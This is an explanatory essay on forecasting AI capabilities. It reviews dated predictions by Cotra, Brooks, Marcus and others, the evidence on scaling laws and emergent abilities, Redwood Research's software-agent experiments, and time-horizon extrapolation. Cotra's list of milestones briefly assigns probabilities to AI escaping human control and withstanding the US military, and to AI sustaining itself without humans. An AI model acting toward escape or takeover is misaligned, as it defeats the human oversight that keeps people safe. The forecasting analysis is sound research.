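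Cotra soon decided that her forecast for METR's time horizon was too low. In January, her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, she expected the true figure to pass 100 hours by December, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026). That is more than double the 40 hours she had given only a 20% chance of being exceeded, which suggests that her January range was too narrow. METR's current tasks are too short to test the new forecast.

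Her errors for 2025 had gone the other way. She overestimated AI scores on nearly every benchmark in a survey she answered in December 2024, and underestimated revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

Cotra also listed four extreme milestones for 2026, which she thought unlikely but not negligible:

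- Full automation of AI research (10%): the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.
- AI that outperforms the leading human expert in every field, at similar speed and cost (5%).
- AI that could maintain itself and multiply if all humans died (2.5%).
- AI that has permanently escaped human control and could withstand the US military (0.5%).

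Her main route to the other three starts with the automation of AI research around the middle of the year. OpenAI's summer figures show no sign that this happened, since people stepped in on most tasks of a few hours. But if 2026 ends without full automation, that would be only weak evidence against her forecast, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance and a rival who gave full automation a 1% chance would have given it 99%. In March she kept her 10% estimate for full automation because she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out, and she thought it much more likely within three to five years.

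### Bounds instead of dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, has been grading the same set of predictions for eight years. He published them on 1 January 2018, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. As Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains, he uses three labels. "No earlier than" a year means that the event will not happen before then, "by" a year means that it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. His entries on robots include these:

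- Dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!").
- A robot that can get around almost any US home, steps and clutter included, will be on sale as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will arrive no earlier than 2048.
- A robot with any real idea of its own existence will not arrive in his lifetime.

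When Brooks labels an event "no earlier than 2030", he means that the probability that it has happened stays close to zero until the end of 2029. After that, it could happen in 2031 or never. "By 2040" means that the probability is close to 100% by that year. Brooks commits to a period in which the event should happen only when he uses both labels, and his prediction about robot hands is the only one of his predictions about robots' abilities that has both.

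Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions have held up much better than his "by" predictions. In mid-2026, he graded seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 early, because he thought the outcomes were already clear (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks 2026). He counted as correct all six "no earlier than" predictions, such as that robots would not give elderly people physical help with several tasks before 2028. The seventh was that private companies would fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He got that wrong, since one of the two companies in the business is still building new vehicles and the other paused its flights in January. Nineteen predictions remain open, none dated before 2030.

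A cautious forecaster will tend to get "no earlier than" predictions right, because they fail only if the event comes early and stay correct if it never comes. Brooks now considers his dates for people living on Mars "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when 2032 and 2036 arrive. In January he judged that his predictions overall had held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Even he sometimes treats a bound as a date. He wrote that his 2030 and 2035 predictions for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had shown one working in a laboratory, but a delay can't make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong.

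Brooks did correctly predict when the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would arrive. He expected it between 2023 and 2027, though he admits he had no idea what it would be, and he counts large language models as its arrival in 2023. Counting them is generous, since by his own account they are built on deep networks.

He also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he said would take much longer but fall short of what companies had promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which still need human help. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation at dark signals that they blocked junctions.

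The distinction is real, but Brooks's score depends heavily on it. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would reach a major US city before 2032. Many Waymo passengers would say they already use one, which would make him wrong by years. He was stricter with himself on another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big US cities before 2028. He counted Waymo's service there, and still expects to be right because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026.

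### Degrees of confidence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, made 25 predictions for 2025. In *Review of past predictions*, he put 17 of them under high confidence, 6 under medium and 2 under low. He was highly confident that there would be no artificial general intelligence (AGI), that models would keep making things up, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. He had medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall. One of his two low-confidence predictions was a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part.

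A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct. That is 94%, about what a calibrated forecaster would get if "high" meant 90% or a little more. But he gave no count for the other eight, so readers can't check whether the high-confidence predictions came true more often than the medium-confidence ones, as they should.

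Many of the seventeen predictions were also easy. About half forecast that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or "reasoning flubs", and most facts about an industry stay true for a year. Marcus also didn't specify how few flubs would make his prediction wrong. His AGI prediction was correct, and it was a better test because he was disagreeing with Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

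Marcus attached no confidence levels to his predictions for 2026. He expected that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that household humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that people would generally come to believe the AI bubble had peaked in 2025. The bubble prediction looks poor after Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but Marcus had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so this does not quite prove him wrong.

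Whether Marcus's AGI prediction is safe depends on how AGI is defined. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term has always meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that success on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of it, even when the task is an open problem in mathematics. On that definition, Marcus's prediction still holds despite November's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge developed with Claude. That is reasonable, since a system could prove theorems and still be unable to organise a wedding. But "flexible competence" has no agreed test, so a sceptic can always ask for more of it.

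Marcus partly addressed this difficulty at the end of 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten sample challenges. Ordinary people could meet some of them, but only exceptional people could meet the others. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number AI had solved was "approximately zero". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof six days later.

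### Probabilities for several dates

The blog post *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, from around the start of 2026, defines three levels of general ability beyond that of current systems and estimates the chance of reaching each within two, five and ten years.

| Level | Requirement | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI-ish" | Better than at least half of people at over 20% of economically meaningful tasks, under constant human supervision | 30% | 50% | 75% |
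| Replacement level | Better than over 90% of people at over 90% of tasks, including many physical ones | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Superintelligence | Better than everyone at everything | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The writer's forecasts in the table also imply several conditional probabilities. Any system at one level meets the requirements of the levels below it, so if replacement-level AI has arrived by 2030, there is a two in three chance (20/30) that superintelligence has too. If AGI-ish systems have not arrived by the end of 2030, they have a one in two chance of arriving in the next five years (25 of the remaining 50 points). For replacement-level AI, that chance is only one in seven (10 of the remaining 70).

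The writer attributes the gap to what each kind of system still needs. AGI-ish systems need better reliability and autonomy, which look like engineering problems that steady work will solve. Replacement-level AI may need something that nobody has discovered, such as a way for systems to retain what they learn from a single experience, and the timing of discoveries is hard to predict. If five years of engineering have not been enough, a discovery is probably still needed.

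The writer is more cautious in the probabilities than in the prose. The writer would be "very surprised" to see replacement-level AI within two years but gives it a 15% chance, close to the chance of rolling a six. None of the forecasts has a deadline before the end of 2027, and even then observers could disagree about which tasks are economically meaningful and whether AI has mastered a fifth of them.

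Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, tied their percentages to much more specific events, many of them adapted from questions on the forecasting site Manifold. Richard Ren and Adam Khoja are among the most optimistic forecasters about the pace of progress, though not about its consequences, and in software and mathematics even they have often been overtaken:

- They gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI agents would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 passed that mark more than a year early.
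- They gave 85% to AI producing, by the end of 2029, a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof may already qualify, but the forecast depends on the verdict of one named mathematician, Daniel Litt.
- They gave 70% to the solution of at least four of the seven Millennium problems by 2040. Grigori Perelman had solved one by 2003. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis both stand, only one more is needed.

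Their forecasts on office work and construction are still unresolved. They give a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to join a company like a remote employee and work alone for weeks, and a 75% chance that by the end of 2033 a crew of robots will build a habitable house without human help.

### Where optimists and sceptics agree

Most of these forecasters think AGI or something close to it is unlikely in the next year or so, which means they disagree less than their reputations suggest. Marcus rules out AGI through 2027, Cotra gave a 95% chance that no system would outperform every expert in 2026, and *AI Capabilities Forecasts* puts replacement-level AI by the end of 2027 at 15%. The difference between a near-zero chance and 15% would still matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI. Ren and Khoja are the exception, because they think a remote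 AI employee that could do much of what people mean by AGI is more likely than not by the end of 2027.

Commentators disagree about how capable robots will be. Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He thinks developers are collecting the wrong data and using training methods that leave out the forces and inertia a physical body has to control. Ren and Khoja give a 60% chance that manufacturers will have made more than a billion general-purpose robots by the end of 2035, each able to handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. Both forecasts could just about come true, because a clumsy robot might meet that definition, but they rest on opposite views of how hard manual work is. Brooks has the better evidence at present. He told Marcus in September that no humanoid robot in use was even 1% as productive as a person.

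The two sides disagree less than they seem to about fabricated answers, often called hallucinations. Marcus was sure that the problem would persist through 2025, and Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that it would be more or less fixed by the end of 2028. Both predictions can be right, and Marcus accepts that AI will presumably overcome such weaknesses someday. Ren and Khoja would also count the problem as fixed if AI systems reliably cited their sources. Brooks expects that useful language models will be able to show which data led to an answer, and that other mechanisms around them will keep them in check. Brooks, Ren and Khoja are describing much the same product, and they disagree mainly about how much the model itself contributes.

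Other disagreements concern what happens after a capability exists. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make outrageously wrong predictions because they jump between the different speeds at which research and deployment move. He estimates that getting from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration alone takes ten to twenty years. Marcus also objects on economic grounds, pointing out that AI has barely affected the global economy. His objection is compatible with Cotra's surprise at how fast AI companies' sales grew in 2025, because he was forecasting profits and she was forecasting revenue, and a company can multiply its revenue while still losing money.

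Ren and Khoja's boldest economic forecast is a 75% chance that world output will double within a four-year period before the end of 2040. That would take growth of about 19% a year. A reader could accept all their forecasts about mathematics and still reject this one, because doubling output also requires firms to reorganise, builders to build factories and power stations, and governments to allow it.

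## Why are some capabilities easier to foresee than others?

Forecasters were wrong by years about research mathematics and still disagree about household robots. But AI developers can accurately predict a new model's average error at predicting text long before they finish training it. That average reflects thousands of skills at once, and predicting which of those skills the model will have is much harder.

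### Why an average is steadier than its parts

Suppose forecasts of AI's scores on 100 skills are each off by about ten points, some too high and some too low, and the errors are independent. The forecast of the average score will be off by only about one point, because most of the errors cancel out. A forecaster can therefore be right about the average while being wrong about nearly every skill. Combined indices such as the ECI are easier to forecast for the same reason. But the errors don't cancel when a surprise, such as a better training method, affects every skill at once, and a steady index doesn't show which skills are about to improve.

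A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its error, which researchers call *loss*, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts this error from the computing power, data and size used in training. The simplest version needs only the computing power, or compute:

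error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because what someone will write next can't be predicted exactly. The rest of the error shrinks as compute grows, with a setting the size of that remainder and b setting how quickly it shrinks. To illustrate, if b is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor, and a thousand times as much removes about half.

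*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the most widely used version, which separates model size from the amount of training data. In simplified notation, it is error = floor + A/p^m + B/d^n, where p is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and d is the amount of training data. Compute is proportional to p × d. If a developer divides compute optimally between size and data, the formula reduces to the simple law, with b = mn/(m + n). For example, when m and n are both 0.3, b is 0.15.

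OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known test of the simple law. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted law very accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a skill, the share of GPT-4's attempts that would solve the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. Most were close. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI could apply the method only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, so it could not predict when a model would first solve a problem that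 all the smaller ones always failed.

OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as its example of a capability that was still hard to predict. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI does not report having made a forecast for this task, but anyone who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

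GPT-4's exam results were just as uneven. OpenAI reported that the model scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam and in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Nobody could have predicted both results from a single measure of its error in predicting text.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By definition, nobody can foresee such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion, with about five times as much compute. The model size and compute at which one company's models made the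 jump were therefore a poor guide to when another company's would.

Wei and colleagues also describe a plausible explanation for failure that turned out to be wrong. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat chance because it was larger, without the major redesign they had proposed. A forecaster who had accepted their explanation would have wrongly expected progress to depend on a new design.

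Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability p^L. On a 20-step task, a model that is 90% reliable on each step succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 82% of the time.

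| Success on each step | Average number of wrong steps in 20 | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The count of wrong steps shows steady improvement down the table, but counting only finished tasks makes the system look useless for a long time and then suddenly capable.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong in the same answers, instead of requiring every digit to be right, scores improved smoothly rather than jumping suddenly. When they gave the models many more questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

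Wei and colleagues had already accepted that such marking could disguise gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. But multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, since the model scores only if it gives the right option the highest probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of these tests to the probability that models place on the wrong options. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong because the probability it gives one wrong answer has risen more.

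The way tests are marked can't explain every sudden jump in performance. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that nobody has conclusively verified the assumptions behind claims of emergence, such as the assumption that the abilities are new, general and not based on memorised training data.

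Later experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to handle the longer sums and those that had not, with few in between. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A single model can therefore acquire a skill suddenly even though the probability of acquiring it rises smoothly.

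Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that chance similarly affects when a skill appears. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that involved continuing a repeated sequence, all the models of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned sooner on average, though runs of the same size learned at very different points in training. A model's ability jumped when it learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability at once.

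A company that trains one flagship model sees only one of the results that chance could have produced. The experiments used small or partly retrained models, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading one, so it is unclear how much chance affects results at full scale. Larger models learn a given skill more reliably, so chance should matter most for skills that a model is barely able to learn, which are usually the ones forecasters want to date.

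Forecasters can use the arithmetic of the 20-step task to foresee the jump only if they have measured success on each step and know how fast it is improving. Raising reliability on each step from 90% to 99% means cutting errors to a tenth. If step errors shrink with compute in the same way as loss, that takes a hundred times as much compute when b is 0.5 and ten thousand times as much when b is 0.25. A modest mistake about b could therefore move the predicted date of the jump by years.

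### Do scaling laws predict scores on tasks?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved along a simple curve as the models' error in predicting text fell. Only 18, or 39%, did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. The trend also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed a clear trend in one research group's results but went up and down in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

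Five months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025). They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted benchmark scores directly from compute. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α differ from one benchmark to another. They fitted it to the smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

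The results conflict less than they appear to. Lourie and colleagues accepted only one family of curves, so a task could fail their test and still follow another predictable curve, including the S-shape that Apple's formula can produce. The 39% therefore probably underestimates the share of tasks that are predictable. Apple's researchers had easier conditions because they trained every model in much the same way, looked only a short distance ahead, and excluded results within five points of random guessing from the fit. Their success shows that a developer who keeps its methods fixed can predict its next model's scores on tasks its current models can already partly do. Outside forecasters rarely know a company's methods and are often asked about tasks on which every model scores zero.

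Other researchers have reduced the error by giving up simple formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the past scores of many models to predict how a score is likely to develop. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. Careful experiments also help. Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that scaling laws for loss hold even in models with only 4 million parameters, provided researchers try enough training settings. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 settings at each size, but could see none with four. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

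Forecasters without access to a company's experiments can use a regression across many published models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. This score is steadier than the average because the many badly trained models have little effect on it. They fitted a curve of these scores to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

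Hard mathematics was the main exception. Newer models kept scoring higher than older ones with the same compute, so a forecaster who relied on the older curve would have predicted scores that were too low. Knowing the compute also helped less than the four good results suggest. Over all six benchmarks, the average error in that share was 2.2 percentage points with the curve and 3.6 with a flat line that ignored compute.

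Forecasters can also use the dates of past results. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that methods that account for when scores were recorded predict the next period's scores better than an average of all past scores does. All of these methods need a benchmark with a record of scores. Nobody has such a record for organising a wedding, so forecasters have to consider what kind of task it is instead.

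### What brings a task early

AI has tended to master tasks early when some or all of these conditions hold: results are easy to check, practice material is plentiful, feedback is quick, the work is digital, and AI systems already score above zero.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from early 2026 about software engineering (SWE), explains why it matters so much that a task is easy to check. A developer can use the checks during training to reward the model's successful attempts. The model can also use them while it works, to find its own mistakes and try again. Redwood thinks the second use matters far more. If only the developer can check a type of task, AI does little better at it than at tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

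The 20-step task shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, but a test reveals every failure and the model can try once more. If the second attempt also has a 90% chance of success, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Without any improvement in the model, reliability on each step rises to 99%, and success on the whole task rises from 12% to 82%.

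Practice matters because AI systems learn little from each example. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026), a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The internet supplies code and mathematics in such quantities, but it has no comparable record of the forces in a hand drying a wine glass.

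Quick feedback lets a system make more attempts. Software tests can finish in seconds, while a laboratory may need years to learn whether it chose the right research programme. Redwood doubts that companies can generally afford to train models through trial and error on tasks as expensive as the largest ones the models will do in use. On a digital task, a developer can also run thousands of copies of a system at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. A robotics company would need thousands of robots to do the same, and a failed attempt may break the object being handled.

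A score above zero helps both forecasters and developers because it shows that the task is within reach and gives them something to extrapolate. They can infer very little from a score of zero, because a system that fails all 100 attempts at a 20-step task could still have a true success rate of nearly 3%, which would mean that it gets about 84% of the steps right, or it could be unable to do any of them.

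Once scores begin to rise, they have often risen quickly. Margondai and colleagues found that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years. On a set of graduate science questions from late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%, and leading models overtook the specialists within about a year. But one to two years is too optimistic as a general rule, because these cases leave out any tasks on which AI started well and then stalled.

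### Software that a computer can check

Large software projects with good automatic tests have all five features. Redwood Research set AI agents to work on two such projects, each of which it thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. A researcher spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. In one case, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but not in others.

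The agents did not finish either project. Their code was low quality, and one program still had bugs and lacked features. Redwood has not named the projects, so outsiders can't check its estimates of how long people would have taken. Even so, the agents did work that would have taken people months, when METR put the 50% time horizon of a leading model at about 12 hours.

For easily checked software that needs few new ideas, Redwood had expected a 50% horizon about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now estimates about twenty times as long, and thinks more than a hundred times is plausible. For a random selection of tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon one-third to one-half as long as METR's. If METR's figure is 12 hours, these estimates imply 240 hours, or six working weeks, for easily checked software and four to six hours for ordinary company work. The same model could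 therefore seem close to replacing engineers or far from it, depending on which tasks a forecaster considers.

Easy checking was not always enough. Redwood also asked its agents to improve something that people had already optimised well, an AI research task that was hard but easy to check. The agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. They mostly tried small adjustments. An agent can learn from tests that its latest change did not help, but it still has to work out what to try next.

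### Three capabilities without a date

**Robot dexterity in homes.** Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Margondai and colleagues. Many of these tasks are easy to check, since anyone can see whether the plates are clean. But practice is slow and expensive, and mistakes can be permanent.

The 12% success rate could have two explanations, which lead to very different forecasts. If every chore had twenty steps and a robot got each step right 90% of the time, it would complete about 12% of chores. Cutting its error rate per step from 10% to 1% would raise that to 82%, so household robots could arrive quite suddenly. But a robot that always managed one chore in eight and never managed the others would also score about 12%, and it might need a separate advance for each remaining chore. To tell these cases apart, forecasters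 would need researchers to publish success rates for each step and each chore, which would be more useful than the overall figure.

**Learning on the job.** A new employee usually stops making a mistake after being corrected several times. Margondai and colleagues write that AI models in use lack this human-like ability to keep learning, and that a model tends to lose what it learned earlier when developers update it on one thing after another. They cite a 2024 review for this, which is old for this field, but Redwood's experience in early 2026 supports it. Redwood's agents needed reminders to tidy their code even though the instructions already covered this, and they were not very good at using advice.

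These observations don't give forecasters a score to track from year to year, so there is no trend to extend. It is also unclear how much the gap matters. Redwood's agents did months of work despite it, because tests kept catching their mistakes. Developers might find a new training method that closes the gap next year, or they might make written notes and constant testing good enough that few customers care.

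Feedback is slowest for **judgement about which research to pursue**, because a bad choice of project may look reasonable for years. Redwood found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle when it tried to automate small safety research projects. Its agents made bad choices or treated weak results as good. Redwood compensated by having them work more thoroughly, though this added low-value work. With that help, they completed well-defined research that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks.

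Redwood believes AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. It thinks judgement depends mainly on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text, and that progress there is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. At the current rate, it expects AI to need at least several more years to match the research judgement of top human experts. It also thought pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, which would bring the date forward. These are one researcher's impressions rather than measurements, but OpenAI's staff also rarely left high-level planning to their agents last summer. The date matters a lot because judgement may limit how far AI research can be automated.

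### Does Moravec's paradox still predict anything?

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers do well at adult intelligence tests or draughts than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly developed and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it difficult because they are not very good at it.

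The paradox seems to describe 2026 well, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while robots failed at most household tasks. It does less well when perception and movement are considered separately. Seeing is as old as moving, but in 2023 OpenAI published an example of GPT-4 explaining the joke in a photograph of a phone with a bulky monitor cable plugged into it. The same model scored at roughly the 6th to 12th percentile in the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students. Moravec's paradox predicts that AI would master the mathematics first. It also doesn't explain why judgement about research should lag behind proofs, because both are recent in evolutionary terms.

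How easily AI can practise a skill and have its work checked explains these cases better than the skill's evolutionary age. The internet has billions of captioned pictures, and a computer can check a proof, but there are few recordings of what hands feel and no quick test of a research plan. Moravec's paradox is still right about physical work, but probably because such work has little data and is slow to practise, rather than because the skills evolved long ago. If evolutionary age is the obstacle, more data from robots should make little difference, but if data is the obstacle, dexterity could improve quickly once companies have enough robots collecting it.

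### Are these features named after the fact?

A sceptic can object that people choose the features after seeing the results. If robots are tested on washing dishes next year, commentators will explain success by saying that clean plates are easy to check, or failure by saying that water and glass are hard to practise with. Most tasks have some of the five features and lack others, and nobody has published weights for combining them. Some statements about future abilities are also vague enough to fit almost any outcome. For example, Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence".

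The objection is strong, but people have used these features to make a few predictions in advance. One is Amodei's division between checkable tasks and the rest, which fits the year's results in mathematics. Redwood also expected AI to do better on easily checked software than on METR's tasks. It did, but Redwood later estimated that it had misjudged the size of the difference by a factor of five. A rule that predicts the order correctly but has errors that large can help someone judge which jobs AI will affect first, but not when it will affect them.

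The Riemann proof also showed that, in mathematics at least, the need for new ideas was a weaker barrier than Redwood's account implied. Redwood expected AI to do best on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The proof was easy to check but needed a great many, and Claude supplied some of them.

Some experimental evidence supports trusting predictions about the order of capabilities more than predictions about how far apart they are. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI models could predict benchmark results from written descriptions alone. Exact scores were hard to predict, but the models were more reliable at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would have the higher score when everything else was equal. That comparison is much easier than one between very different tasks.

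In a bolder prediction that could still fail, Redwood expects that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas but take people years or even decades. It expects 90% success only on tasks that take people hours or days. METR's current tasks are far too short to test this prediction, and Redwood did not specify a set of tasks that would. Unless someone builds one, supporters and critics will be able to choose different projects in January 2027 and reach opposite conclusions.

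## How is a trend turned into a date, and how large is the error?

Features such as easy checking and plentiful practice suggest which capabilities will come first, but not when. To get a date, most forecasters extend a trend. They choose a measure of progress, work out how fast it is growing, decide what level counts as the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

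waiting time = doubling time × log2(required level / present level)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the target level and the present level gives the number of doublings between them. A level eight times the present one is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Suppose the leading 50% time horizon is 16 hours, about the longest that METR can measure reliably, and the milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The milestone is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which gives a wait of about 10 months. If the milestone is instead a working year of 2,000 hours and the doubling time is 207 days, close to the seven months that METR first reported, the wait is about 47 months.

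| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days per doubling | Wait at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 23 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 47 months |

The longest wait is almost five times the shortest, because the slower doubling time multiplies the wait by 2.3 and the harder requirement multiplies it by 2.1. The present horizon usually matters less. If it is 8 or 32 hours rather than 16, the date moves by one doubling, which is three months at the faster rate and seven at the slower one. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, so the date could vary by 11 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

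An error in the present or required level shifts the date by the same amount however distant the milestone is, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling still needed. If the doubling time is off by 20%, the 10-month forecast is off by two months and the 47-month forecast by more than nine.

### Choosing what to measure

The formula works for any success rate, but a forecaster who wants a date for reliable AI should start from the 80% horizon. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Starting from 4 hours instead of 16 adds two doublings, or 6 to 14 months.

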